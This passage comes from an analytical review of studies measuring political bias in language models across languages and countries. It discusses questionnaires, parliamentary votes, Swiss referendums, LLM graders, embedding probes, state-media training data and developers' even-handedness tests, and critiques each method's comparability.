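The statistical criterion probably matters most. A model that strongly agrees in French and merely agrees in English gets different PCT scores, but the difference disappears once researchers reduce both answers to "agree". Weeber and colleagues also compared languages with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the answers in each language as a separate group and ignores the fact that the same statements appear in all of them. Suppose agreement with 19 law-and-order statements ranges from 5 to 95 percent in English, and every figure is five points lower in French. Comparing each statement with its translation, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did,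 would reveal the shift. The Kruskal-Wallis test would miss it because the figures in both languages are spread widely over almost the same range.

Their regression is also limited because it includes separate language effects for each model and uses Mixtral as the reference. With the usual coding, the headline language coefficients therefore describe Mixtral, the most reliable of the six models, rather than an average model.

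The study therefore gives good evidence that these models' political leanings don't change with each Western language. It gives weaker evidence that their scores are interchangeable across languages, because a non-significant difference can still be large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots. It doesn't support comparisons between countries, because it pools statements from several European countries and changes only their language.

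### Votes in three parliaments

Voting advice applications cover a few dozen issues that their organisers choose. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on motions that parliaments voted on, with 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The researchers gave models the part of each motion that proposes an action, without the arguments for it, and told them to vote for or against. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain. The models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, were small or are now old.

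The researchers then placed the models on the economic and GAL-TAN scales of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES). Experts have never rated the models, but they have rated most of the parties, and the parties have voting records. A method called partial least squares finds the combinations of votes that vary most closely with the parties' expert ratings. It produces a formula $f$ for each country, which the researchers apply unchanged to the models:

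$$f(\text{party's votes}) \approx \text{party's CHES position}, \qquad f(\text{model's votes}) = \text{model's estimated position}$$

Leaving out one party at a time and predicting its position from its votes recovered between 81 and 97 percent of the variance in positions. If the parties' positions have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, the typical error is still about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

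In Norway the models landed near the left-wing and green parties, and in Spain between the moderate left and the centre. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have centre-left economic positions and "liberal-progressive" cultural values in all three countries. The Dutch GAL-TAN scores don't fit this conclusion. The models scored about 5 to 6, in the middle of the scale, while the Dutch progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. But when the researchers counted matching votes, the same models agreed most with left-wing and progressive parties and least with the far right.

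The mapping may be responsible for this conflict. The formula works for parties because their votes on different motions follow consistent patterns, and it was fitted to at most 14 Dutch parties. A model that sides with the left on some motions and answers others erratically has a record unlike any party's. The formula may place such a model near the middle because the model's votes are inconsistent, even if it has no moderate views.

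The mapping also assumes that a vote means the same thing for a model as for a party. Parties sometimes oppose a motion they like because a coalition partner objects, and a model has no coalition partners. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing parties, a model that tends to answer "for" will score as left-wing.

The models' positions are less comparable between countries than the parties' are, because each country has its own formula, motions, period and language. As a group, the models were closer to the left and libertarian end in Norway than in the Netherlands, but a difference between the two formulas could produce this pattern. The positions are more useful for comparing models within one parliament. The broad finding that no model votes like the far right in any of the three countries is fairly safe, because the raw agreement rates support it.

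In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on the mapping, Chen and colleagues told the models that a particular party had proposed the motion, and measured how much support changed compared with the same motion without a party name. Most models became less supportive when the named party was on the right, such as the Dutch PVV or Spain's Vox. The effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. The motion's text and language are the same in both versions, so neither can explain the change. The size of the effect is harder to compare between countries, because a model can withdraw support only from motions it would otherwise have supported.

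### One electorate, four languages

Swiss referendums offer the cleanest way to separate the effect of language from the effect of country. The whole country votes on the same proposals several times a year, and the government publishes an explanation of each one in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. The French summaries are plainly about Switzerland, so if a model's answer changes in French, the reason is not that it is answering about France. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked for a yes or a no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the German summaries, which left eight usable models.

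| Model | Same answer in every language (%) | Expected by chance (%) | Yes in German (%) | Yes in French (%) | Yes in Italian (%) | Yes in Romansh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 13 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8 | 13 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3 | 12 | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3 | 61 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2 | 14 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 |
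| Command A | 77.1 | 12 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3 | 20 | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 |

The "expected by chance" column, calculated from the yes rates, gives the share of referendums on which a model would give the same answer in every language if its answers in one language were unrelated to those in the others. Qwen and Grok are equally consistent, but Grok would reach 61 percent by chance because it rejects almost every proposal.

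Mistral refused 42 percent of the Romansh summaries, so its 82 percent yes rate in Romansh comes from about 28 answers. If the refusals counted as "no", the rate would be about 48 percent. Barmettler also leaves refusals out of the consistency figure, which slightly inflates Mistral's 50.0 percent because only the remaining answers have to agree. In pairwise tests, only Llama and Mistral showed significant language differences, and Llama's always involved Italian.

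Slanted translation probably didn't cause Llama's 94 percent yes rate in Italian. If the Italian summaries had made the proposals sound more attractive, GPT-5.4 and Claude should also have said yes more often in Italian, and they didn't. This argument is weaker if those models remembered the referendums, because a model that recalls a result will give the same answer in every language, however the text reads. GPT-5.4's German answers matched the actual result in 97.9 percent of the referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy for referendums held after a model's release, but for some models there were only eight of these.

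German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently on Europe, welfare and the army. Across the 48 referendums, the gap between the models' German and French answers didn't follow the gap between these two groups of voters (the correlation was −0.23 and not significant). The test was weak, with only a 55 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but the results give no sign that a French prompt makes a model vote like a French-speaking Swiss.

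The referendum results therefore support comparisons between languages only on Swiss questions. They can't show whether a model is further left in Switzerland than in Germany.

### Principles, proposals and bills

Barmettler also tested 66 models on 67 German-only questions from Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application, and compared them with 184 elected members of the National Council. The models clustered left of the parliament's centre and generally agreed less with parties further to the right. For the eight models tested on both Smartvote and the referendums, the average rank correlation between a party's position and the model's agreement with it was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most with the Centre party. Barmettler concludes that models favour progressive principles in the abstract but move to the centre on concrete decisions.

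"Abstract" describes Smartvote poorly, though, because one of its questions proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is far more specific than anything in the PCT. A more accurate description would separate principles, such as whether the rich pay too much tax, from policy proposals, such as the minimum wage, and from bills, which either become law or leave the existing rules in place.

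Tests that ask models to vote on proposals also measure their preference for the status quo. Grok voted no on 91 percent of the referendums where "yes" was the progressive answer and on 94 percent of those where "yes" was the conservative answer. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects change will disagree with them more, whatever its politics. This explains the results for Grok and Mistral well, but not those for the other six models, which voted yes about half the time.

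Memorisation may be a better explanation for some of those six. Barmettler argues that memorised results can't explain the move to the centre, because knowing a result does not determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that reproduces the results will agree most with the parties that were usually on the winning side. If the Centre party won more of these votes than the Social Democrats, recall alone would make the model look centrist.

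The scoring also changed. Smartvote gives partial credit, so "rather yes" and "rather no" still count as 75 percent agreement, while a referendum answer either matches or doesn't. Barmettler says this can lower overall agreement but shouldn't change which parties come first.

There was also no significant correlation between a model's Smartvote position and whether it leaned left or right on the referendums. This is weak evidence that the two tests measure different things, because there were only eight models and their Smartvote positions varied little. Even so, the change in party agreement is a good reason not to compare a model's questionnaire score in one country with its referendum score in another.

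### Eight Swedish parties

Bruinsma and colleagues asked models to write texts instead of choosing answers. They paired each of 107 proposals with each of 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, with neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of each prompt. They gave six models all the prompts in Swedish shortly before the September 2026 election and collected 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each text from +2 (entirely for the proposal) to −2 (entirely against). Human coders had not finished checking a sample of these grades when the study appeared.

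Voting advice applications supplied party positions on 97 of the proposals, coded −2, −1, +1 or +2. For each model, the researchers averaged the grades of its responses to the neutral prompts and measured the distance from that average to each party's position. Grok, for example, averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, which is 0.54 from the Liberals (−1), 1.54 from the Social Democrats (−2) and 2.46 from the Left Party (+2).

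Across all 97 proposals, the Social Democrats were the closest party for every model, at average distances of 1.45 to 1.52. But Grok was almost equally close to the conservative Moderates, and ChatGPT to the Centre Party. None of the differences between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study doesn't show that any model prefers the Social Democrats.

The distance measure also favours parties with moderate answers. A model that always wrote balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, and its distance from a party would equal the average strength of that party's opinions. The model would be closest to whichever party chose "completely agree" and "completely disagree" least often. ChatGPT, which wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, was furthest from the Left Party and the Christian Democrats, which are on opposite sides of Swedish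 politics.

Some of the "neutral" prompts weren't neutral either. One asked for an essay on why Sweden *should* adopt the euro. With these prompts, no model wrote mostly against any proposal. Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. The scores probably reflect willingness to argue for whatever the prompt proposes, as well as any political leaning. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all six received the same prompts. Grok's scores on the same two proposals, −0.46 and +1.92, are clearly more conservative than the others'.

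Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their results with an American study in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and suggest that political context matters. It may, but being closest to one of two American parties is not comparable to being closest to one of eight Swedish parties. Without a way to link the two party systems, their study can only place the models within Swedish politics.

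### Which party a chatbot recommends

Other researchers ask chatbots which party a particular voter should choose. This measures the advice users receive, which can differ from the model's own answers to political statements. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) found that following a model's advice would bring most respondents closer to a party that shares their views. But the model recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters to parties on policy did, and it hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, a newer German party.

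Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested five models with web search on 36,300 imaginary voter profiles during Japan's 2026 election. When a profile included a left-wing view, such as opposition to amending the constitution, all five became much more likely to recommend the Communist Party, although other parties held the same position. When profiles contained no policy views, the models showed no uniform left-wing bias, though two of them refused more than half the time to recommend any party.

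Miyazaki and Hall attribute the Communist Party's advantage to its website and newspaper being open to AI systems, while major Japanese newspapers block them. If this explanation is right, a model with web search could give different political advice in two countries because different websites are available, even if the model treats both languages alike. The German and Japanese studies cannot be used to rank the two countries by bias, since each measures recommendations among its own country's parties.

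### Statements shared by several countries

In European Parliament elections, unlike in purely national tests, parties in several countries answer the same questionnaire. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (2024) used one such questionnaire, EUANDI, with answers from the five most popular parties in each of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) used the same project's map, which has left-right and anti-EU to pro-EU axes, to place versions of a Llama model trained on the speeches of European party groups.

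Shared statements can serve as bridges between party systems if they work the same way in each. Researchers could check this against CHES, because German and Spanish parties with the same CHES economic position should give similar answers to an economic statement. If the Spanish parties consistently agreed more, the statement would have differential item functioning (DIF) between the two countries, regardless of how a language model answered it. With five parties per country, this check would detect only very large differences. The 2024 voting-assistant study also tested its models only in English, so it can't show whether the statements work the same way for a model in German, French, Italian and Spanish.

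## Evidence from the texts that models write

Many researchers give models the kinds of writing tasks that users request, such as drafting a letter, outlining a report or explaining a dispute, and measure how favourably the texts treat each issue. Few users ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", so this method captures what they would read, including the balanced summaries that a forced choice hides. The score also doesn't depend on a model's tendency to pick certain answer options.

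Someone still has to score the texts, and the scoring can vary between languages, much as the way questionnaire items work can. If a grader calls a mildly approving essay "neutral" in English and "favourable" in Chinese, the model will seem to hold different views in the two languages. The grader therefore has to apply the same standard in every language.

### The grader as an instrument

The grader can be a person, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model that follows written instructions. Suppose the texts in language $g$ are really favourable, balanced and unfavourable in the shares $p_g$, and the table $M_g$ gives the grader's probability of assigning each label to each kind of text. The shares that the researcher sees are $q_g = M_g\,p_g$. If the real shares are the same in languages A and B,

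$$q_A - q_B = (M_A - M_B)\,p$$

Suppose 60 percent of the texts are balanced in both languages, and the grader mislabels 5 percent of the balanced English texts as favourable but 15 percent of the balanced Chinese texts. The share of favourable texts will look six percentage points higher in Chinese.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, checked their grader in English and Chinese before using it. Native speakers labelled 250 texts in each language, and the researchers compared the labels from six language models with the speakers' labels. Their measure, macro F1, averages accuracy over all the labels and is 1 for a perfect grader. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, so they chose it. Other candidates' scores differed more between the languages, with Grok 3 mini better in English (0.75 against 0.67) and Qwen 3 better in Chinese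 (0.76 against 0.71).

Equal accuracy is some evidence of invariance but doesn't establish it. A grader can have the same F1 in both languages even if its English errors fall in both directions and its Chinese errors all lean toward "favourable". The estimates are also rough, with a 95 percent interval for Gemini in English of 0.67 to 0.89. The human labels might not be comparable between languages either, since the English and Chinese annotators rated different texts, much as Swedish and Polish experts rate different parties. A third annotator settled disagreements in both languages, but this helps only with texts on which the first two disagreed.

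A study in one language doesn't require a grader that is consistent across languages. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes Swedish election texts that Gemini graded. If Gemini's grades were too generous, they were probably about equally generous for all six models.

The grader's instructions also set the zero point. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested models in several languages for the evaluation company Vals AI. One criterion for a "pro-China lean" is that a response describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. Using one standpoint is a reasonable way to keep the scores comparable, but many readers in China would put the zero point elsewhere. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that an answer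 is neutral when as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their view, and the two sides approve at the same rate. This definition replaces the researcher's standpoint with the public's, which differs by country, so an answer that is neutral in Germany may not be neutral in Turkey even if perfectly translated.

Graders also have to decide which part of an answer to score. In September 2026 Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, which audits chatbots across languages, found that Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian in Ukrainian and rejected the label in French. Answers in both languages acknowledged the party's ties to Russia, but the French ones used "pro-Russian" in a narrower sense. Graders would therefore report a political shift if they recorded whether an answer accepted the label, but very little shift if they recorded the facts it gave.

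Some researchers choose tasks that require less judgement to grade. *We're Cooked!* (2026) gives models a recipe and a politically framed request to translate it that doesn't name the target language, then records which language they choose. A grader can identify a language more reliably than a stance, but this method only works for disputes in which the choice of language is political.

### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

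Lim and Röttger wanted to separate the effect of the prompt language from that of the country where a model was developed. They grouped 13,374 news articles by topic and chose 30 issues concerning China from American media and 30 concerning the United States from Chinese media. They inserted each issue into 100 writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss, with three framings and in two languages. This gives 36,000 prompts, which they put to two American models and two Chinese ones. (The stance results seem to use only one of the three framings, because the published test statistics imply about 12,000 texts per model.)

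Gemini rated each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", or labelled it a refusal. The table gives the share of texts that were mostly or only favourable minus the share that were mostly or only unfavourable, in percentage points.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
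| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | 23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | 28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On China-related issues, all four models were more favourable in Chinese, by 17 to 43 points. On US-related issues, the American models became more favourable in Chinese and the Chinese models became less favourable. Lim and Röttger's conclusion that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States therefore holds in full only for the Chinese models. Some of the "US" issues, such as the role of giant pandas in diplomacy and closer cooperation between China and Russia against America, are also not about approval of the United States.

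A uniform grader bias towards Chinese texts can't explain the whole pattern. If Gemini rated all Chinese texts more favourably, DeepSeek and Qwen should have scored higher in Chinese on US issues too, but they scored lower. Such a bias may still add a few points to the gaps on China.

To compare the two influences, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions of labels are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $A$,

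$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{A_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{A_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. The language effect is the divergence between English and Chinese texts from models of the same origin. The origin effect is the divergence between texts from American and Chinese models in the same language. Overall, language had a slightly larger effect than origin (0.066 against 0.056). Averaging the published figures for individual issues gives 0.109 for language and 0.083 for origin on China-related issues, and 0.044 for language and 0.058 for origin on US-related issues.

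Some topics are large exceptions to these averages. The two largest origin effects in the study are for the treatment of Uyghurs (0.467, against 0.172 for language) and control over Tibet (0.414 against 0.167), although the paper's abstract describes language as dominant particularly on sovereignty and human rights in China. Language mattered most for Chinese foreign influence campaigns, the response to COVID-19, Xi Jinping's approach to governance, and technological self-reliance.

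Differences in wording between the two languages may explain part of this list. In English, "foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation, while the Chinese version is closer to a drive for influence abroad. The Chinese for "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" means roughly his way of governing the country, and it sounds respectful and classical. Such wording might well lead a writer to produce a warmer text. The Chinese version of the COVID-19 item refers plainly to the measures China took, yet the item's language effect is still eleven times its origin effect. So translation probably inflates some of the gaps but is not the main cause of all of them.

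"Origin" combines several possible influences on a model's answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese models may answer differently because of government regulation or because they learned from different text, and that the state also shapes that text. Lim and Röttger likewise treat their origin results as descriptive, though their design does separate origin from prompt language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by contrast, directly compares Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English, which shows the combined effect of language and origin but not how much each contributes.

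Other tests give mixed results on whether language matters. *The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) found ideological differences when a model analysed the same contested document through Russian and Ukrainian prompts. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked about disputes between pairs of countries and found only marginal differences between English and Russian, French or Chinese. Policy Genome found that, in two of three rounds, Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled an election but denied it in English and Romanian. The same audits found no meaningful language difference for any of seven models on two questions about American elections. The effect of language therefore seems to depend heavily on the topic, so a gap between languages measured on Chinese politics is a poor guide to the gap on taxes.

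### A scale made from each model's own texts

*Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) is a much broader study, covering 11 models from five countries, 16 languages and 14 social and political topics. Each combination of model, language and topic is a "cell". There are 2,464 cells with about 30 model-written passages each, or about 74,000 passages in total. Each passage argues for a position, argues against it or is neutral.

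Wang's method measures whether neutral passages lean one way without asking a grader to judge them. It first converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. For each cell, it then fits a simple statistical model called a linear probe to find the direction in these numbers that best separates the cell's pro passages from its con passages. If the cell's neutral passages lie closer to the pro passages along this direction, its neutral point leans pro.

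A simplified version with a single dimension shows what this achieves. Let the neutral position be

$$n = \frac{x_{\text{neutral}} - x_{\text{con}}}{x_{\text{pro}} - x_{\text{con}}}$$

so that 0 means identical to the con passages and 1 identical to the pro passages.

| Case | Con | Neutral | Pro | Neutral position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | −4 | 1 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Language B, where everything is 3 higher | −1 | 4 | 7 | 0.63 |
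| Language C, where con passages are milder | −2 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |

Some feature of language B moves all the passages by the same amount, so the position doesn't change. Stretching the whole scale wouldn't change it either. This is an advantage over a grader with fixed categories, which would score every passage in language B as more favourable.

The pro and con passages serve as anchoring vignettes, but vignettes are fixed descriptions, whereas the model writes these passages itself. The method therefore assumes that pro and con passages are equally extreme in every language. If a model softens its criticism of a policy in one language, the results will wrongly show that its *neutral* writing has moved. In language C, for example, the neutral passages are exactly where they were in language A, but their position relative to the pro and con passages falls from 0.63 to 0.50 because the con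 passages are less harsh.

The probe may also pick up differences other than stance, such as angrier language or more legal vocabulary in passages against a policy. Small cells make this more likely. If a third of each cell's passages are neutral, about 20 remain to train the probe. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so with that few passages the probe can almost always find some direction that separates the two groups.

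By this measure, the prompt language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variance in the neutral point as the choice of model did. Because variance is a squared quantity, a user who switches languages will on average see the neutral point move about 2.2 times as far as one who switches chatbots.

The models also partly shared this pattern. Wang correlated each model's profile of neutral points across languages and topics with the average profile of the other ten, and the mean correlation was 0.61. The other models therefore predict a little over a third of the variation in a given model's profile (0.61 squared is 0.37). Much of the remainder may be noise, since each neutral point comes from only a few passages. Some of the agreement may also come from topics instead of languages. Unless the calculation first removes the average for each topic, the profiles will correlate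 even without any shared effect of language if, for example, neutral passages on climate change lean toward the pro side in every language and every model.

### Shared shifts and model-specific shifts

A largely shared pattern seems to conflict with results from the Political Compass Test (PCT). Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that in French, GPT-3.5's economic score shifted far to the right, while the scores of three newer models shifted to the left. There are several ways to reconcile the two studies.

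The clash depends heavily on GPT-3.5. The other four models all became more libertarian in French, and none moved clearly to the right on economics. Newer models may have become more alike. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared the meaning of texts written in response to the same prompts in 13 languages. Texts by two different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for texts by two people, and the models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque. The paper measured similarity of content in general, not of political stance, but its results make a shared language profile less surprising.

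The PCT also adds topics together, which can hide a shared pattern. Suppose French moves every model 2 points to the right on immigration and 2 points to the left on taxes. Model A has an extra tendency of half a point to the right on both topics, and model B half a point to the left. Their shifts are then:

| | Immigration | Taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |

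The two profiles are very similar, but their totals move in opposite directions because the shared parts cancel and only the model-specific parts remain. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that some models moved left on certain economic statements and right on others, so this kind of cancellation can occur in practice.

The two tests also observe different behaviour. Models differ in how they use the PCT's answer options, and Wang's models chose no options.

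Some of the shared pattern may come from the test itself, which was the same for all 11 models in each language. If the Swahili word for a topic is more positive than the English one, every model's neutral passages may drift toward "pro" in Swahili. This would look like a strong language effect that can be predicted well from other models. The separate probes remove this effect only if the word shifts the pro and con passages as much as the neutral ones. Common training data and a common translation fault would therefore both be expected to produce a shared shift. The PCT reversals are more informative here because a uniform translation effect can't produce them on its own, though they rest on far fewer models.

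Both studies are probably partly right. Language probably has effects that vary by topic but are shared by many models, along with smaller effects that differ between models. A single left-right total can make the smaller effects look like the only ones.

### Tracing a gap to the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) provides the best evidence that a language gap can reflect a model's real behaviour. Waight and colleagues started from a possible cause, the Chinese state's control of the press, and traced its influence from the training data to the models' answers, whereas most studies observe a gap first and then argue about its cause.

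Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched for long sequences of words from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of this text.

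Developers don't publish the training data of commercial models, so the researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

In the central experiment, the researchers trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of other web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. For example, the original model answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?", while the copy trained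 on scripted news rejected the description and referred to a "people's democracy".

This design rules out explanations that remain possible in other studies, such as translation error. The trained copy and the original answered the same questions in the same language, so a translation error would affect both, and the difference between them must come from the added text. However, all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese-language writing in general. The scripted news had the strongest effect, and subject matter alone doesn't explain this, because unscripted news on similar events had a weaker effect.

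The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap in a commercial chatbot has the same cause. The answers of a model with little Chinese in its original training may be unusually easy to change. For commercial models, Waight and colleagues rely on comparisons between languages. In a pre-registered experiment, GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the result also held for prompts from real users. These comparisons require someone to judge answers in both languages by the same standard.

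The final study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. Models described a country's government more favourably in its own language when its media were less free. Good Authority, a political science site, reports the same pattern in a version with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries. Translation errors could make answers in one language too favourable, but they would produce this trend only if they grew worse as press freedom declined. The trend is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much independent text exists in their languages.

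State media can also reach a model after training. When Policy Genome tested models with web search, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. The audit can't establish whether the models used these pages.

A fair political probe will sometimes find a real gap between languages. A researcher who assumed that models hold the same views in every language, and adjusted the scores until they matched, would erase the effect that Waight and colleagues found. However, their evidence concerns attitudes to governments and their leaders, and doesn't show that a left-right gap between English and French has a similar origin.

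### The probability of a party's own words

Lerner and Yvon avoid both questions and graders. A language model processes a text in small pieces, words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each piece given what came before. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, $P(t)$. For a text with $C$ characters, the measure is bits per character:

$$\text{BPC}(t) = -\frac{1}{C}\log_2 P(t)$$

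A low value means that the model predicts the text well. Lerner and Yvon regard a model as fair if it predicts all parties' texts equally well.

Longer texts are easier to predict per character because the model has more context, and some parties' texts are longer than others'. The researchers therefore sampled the texts so that each party in a language had a similar mix of lengths. Spelling differences also mean that figures in bits per character aren't directly comparable across languages. For example, the Czech word *puč* has three characters and the German *Putsch* has six.

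To combine results across languages, they ranked five party families in each language by how predictable their texts were. The most predictable family got 4 points and the least predictable got 0, so equal treatment should give each family an average of 2. Across manifestos in ten languages, social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Conservatives averaged above 2 for every model. The model's size and developer made little difference.

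Ranking removes differences in spelling between languages, but it also discards the size of the gaps. The method can show that nationalists come last in both Czech and German, but not whether a model treats them worse in Czech. An average rank can also mislead, because a family that came first in five languages and last in the other five would average exactly 2 and look fairly treated. For speeches in the European Parliament, which exist in parallel translations, Lerner and Yvon could do better by dividing by the length of the English version, which gives the same speech the same divisor in every language.

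The political meaning of a text's low probability is less clear. A model may assign a low probability to a party's manifesto because its opinions are rare, its style is unusual, or few websites repeat its phrases. Among Portuguese manifestos, those of the far-right party Chega were the least predictable for all ten models. In parliament, however, speeches by the left-wing party Livre and the conservative CDS were about as hard to predict as Chega's. These results fit a difference in style or vocabulary at least as well as they fit a bias against the far right.

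Models also translated the speeches of less predictable parties less well, so the measure has practical consequences. Predictability hardly changed when developers trained a model to follow instructions, with a correlation of 0.99 between the values before and after training across parties in the European Parliament. Using questionnaires, however, Faulborn and colleagues found that instruction-trained models were further left than the models they came from. The two methods probably measure different things, namely how familiar a party's language is to a model and which positions the model states when asked.

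### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Companies that build chatbots also test them for political bias, mostly by comparing responses to opposing requests. In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation with several prompts on each topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks the responses for faults such as stating a personal opinion or covering only one side. Anthropic published an evaluation in November 2025 that uses pairs of prompts, such as a request for an essay defending a policy and a request for one attacking it. A grading model judges whether the chatbot fulfills both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. Both evaluations started with English prompts about American politics.

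Paired prompts are useful for comparing languages because if a grader scores every text in one language too generously by the same amount, the error cancels within each pair. The error doesn't cancel if the grader is more generous to one side. For example, a grader that rates arguments against immigration as less convincing in Swedish than in English will produce a false asymmetry in the Swedish scores.

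The pairs also require two opposing sides. American politics has them, but a liberal and a conservative prompt about gun laws have no natural equivalent in a country with eight parties, or in one where traditional views go with support for state ownership. Translating the prompts would test how a model discusses American disputes in another language, not how it handles the disputes of the people who speak that language.

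In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had scored 99 percent on its even-handedness evaluation. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no mention of the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result in the pages it consulted. The site ran its own 36 pairs through two of the Claude models, with a judge from another company, and found even-handed answers on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 98 percent. The test supports the claim that the models are mostly even-handed, but it can't confirm the 99 percent figure.

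A score this close to the maximum also can't be used to rank models or to replace a test in other languages. Wang judged 14.5 percent of pairs asymmetric across 16 languages. Most of these pairs were about gender, immigration and climate change, and the asymmetry was in the same direction for all 11 models. Wang's figure and Anthropic's come from different models, topics and criteria, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of language.

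Wang treats the asymmetry between pro and con texts and the position of the neutral text as separate components of bias. A paired test measures only the asymmetry. A model could write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax in both English and Polish, yet describe the tax more favourably in Polish than in English when a user asks only for an explanation.

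## What a comparable evaluation across languages would need

An evaluation needs to be comparable only in the respects its conclusion depends on. A German newspaper that wants to know which of two chatbots is further left in German does not need a French translation of the test. A company that wants to publish a single worldwide political score needs the test to work the same way in every language and country. Researchers should therefore decide what they want to claim before they write any test items.

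### What each claim requires

| Claim | What has to be comparable | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| In French, model A is left of model B | how the items work for the two models | the order holds across runs, rewordings and a second questionnaire |
| On the same country's issues, model A is further left in French than in English | wording, answer options and grading in both languages (scalar invariance) | bilingual people answer both versions alike, and independent translations give similar results |
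| Model A is closer to one German party than to another, or left of most Germans | the model's answers and the Germans' answers to the same items | the items place German parties and voters correctly, and neutral answers don't drive the result |
| Model A is further from the average voter in Germany than in Poland | the unit of the scale (metric invariance) | loadings are equal in both countries |
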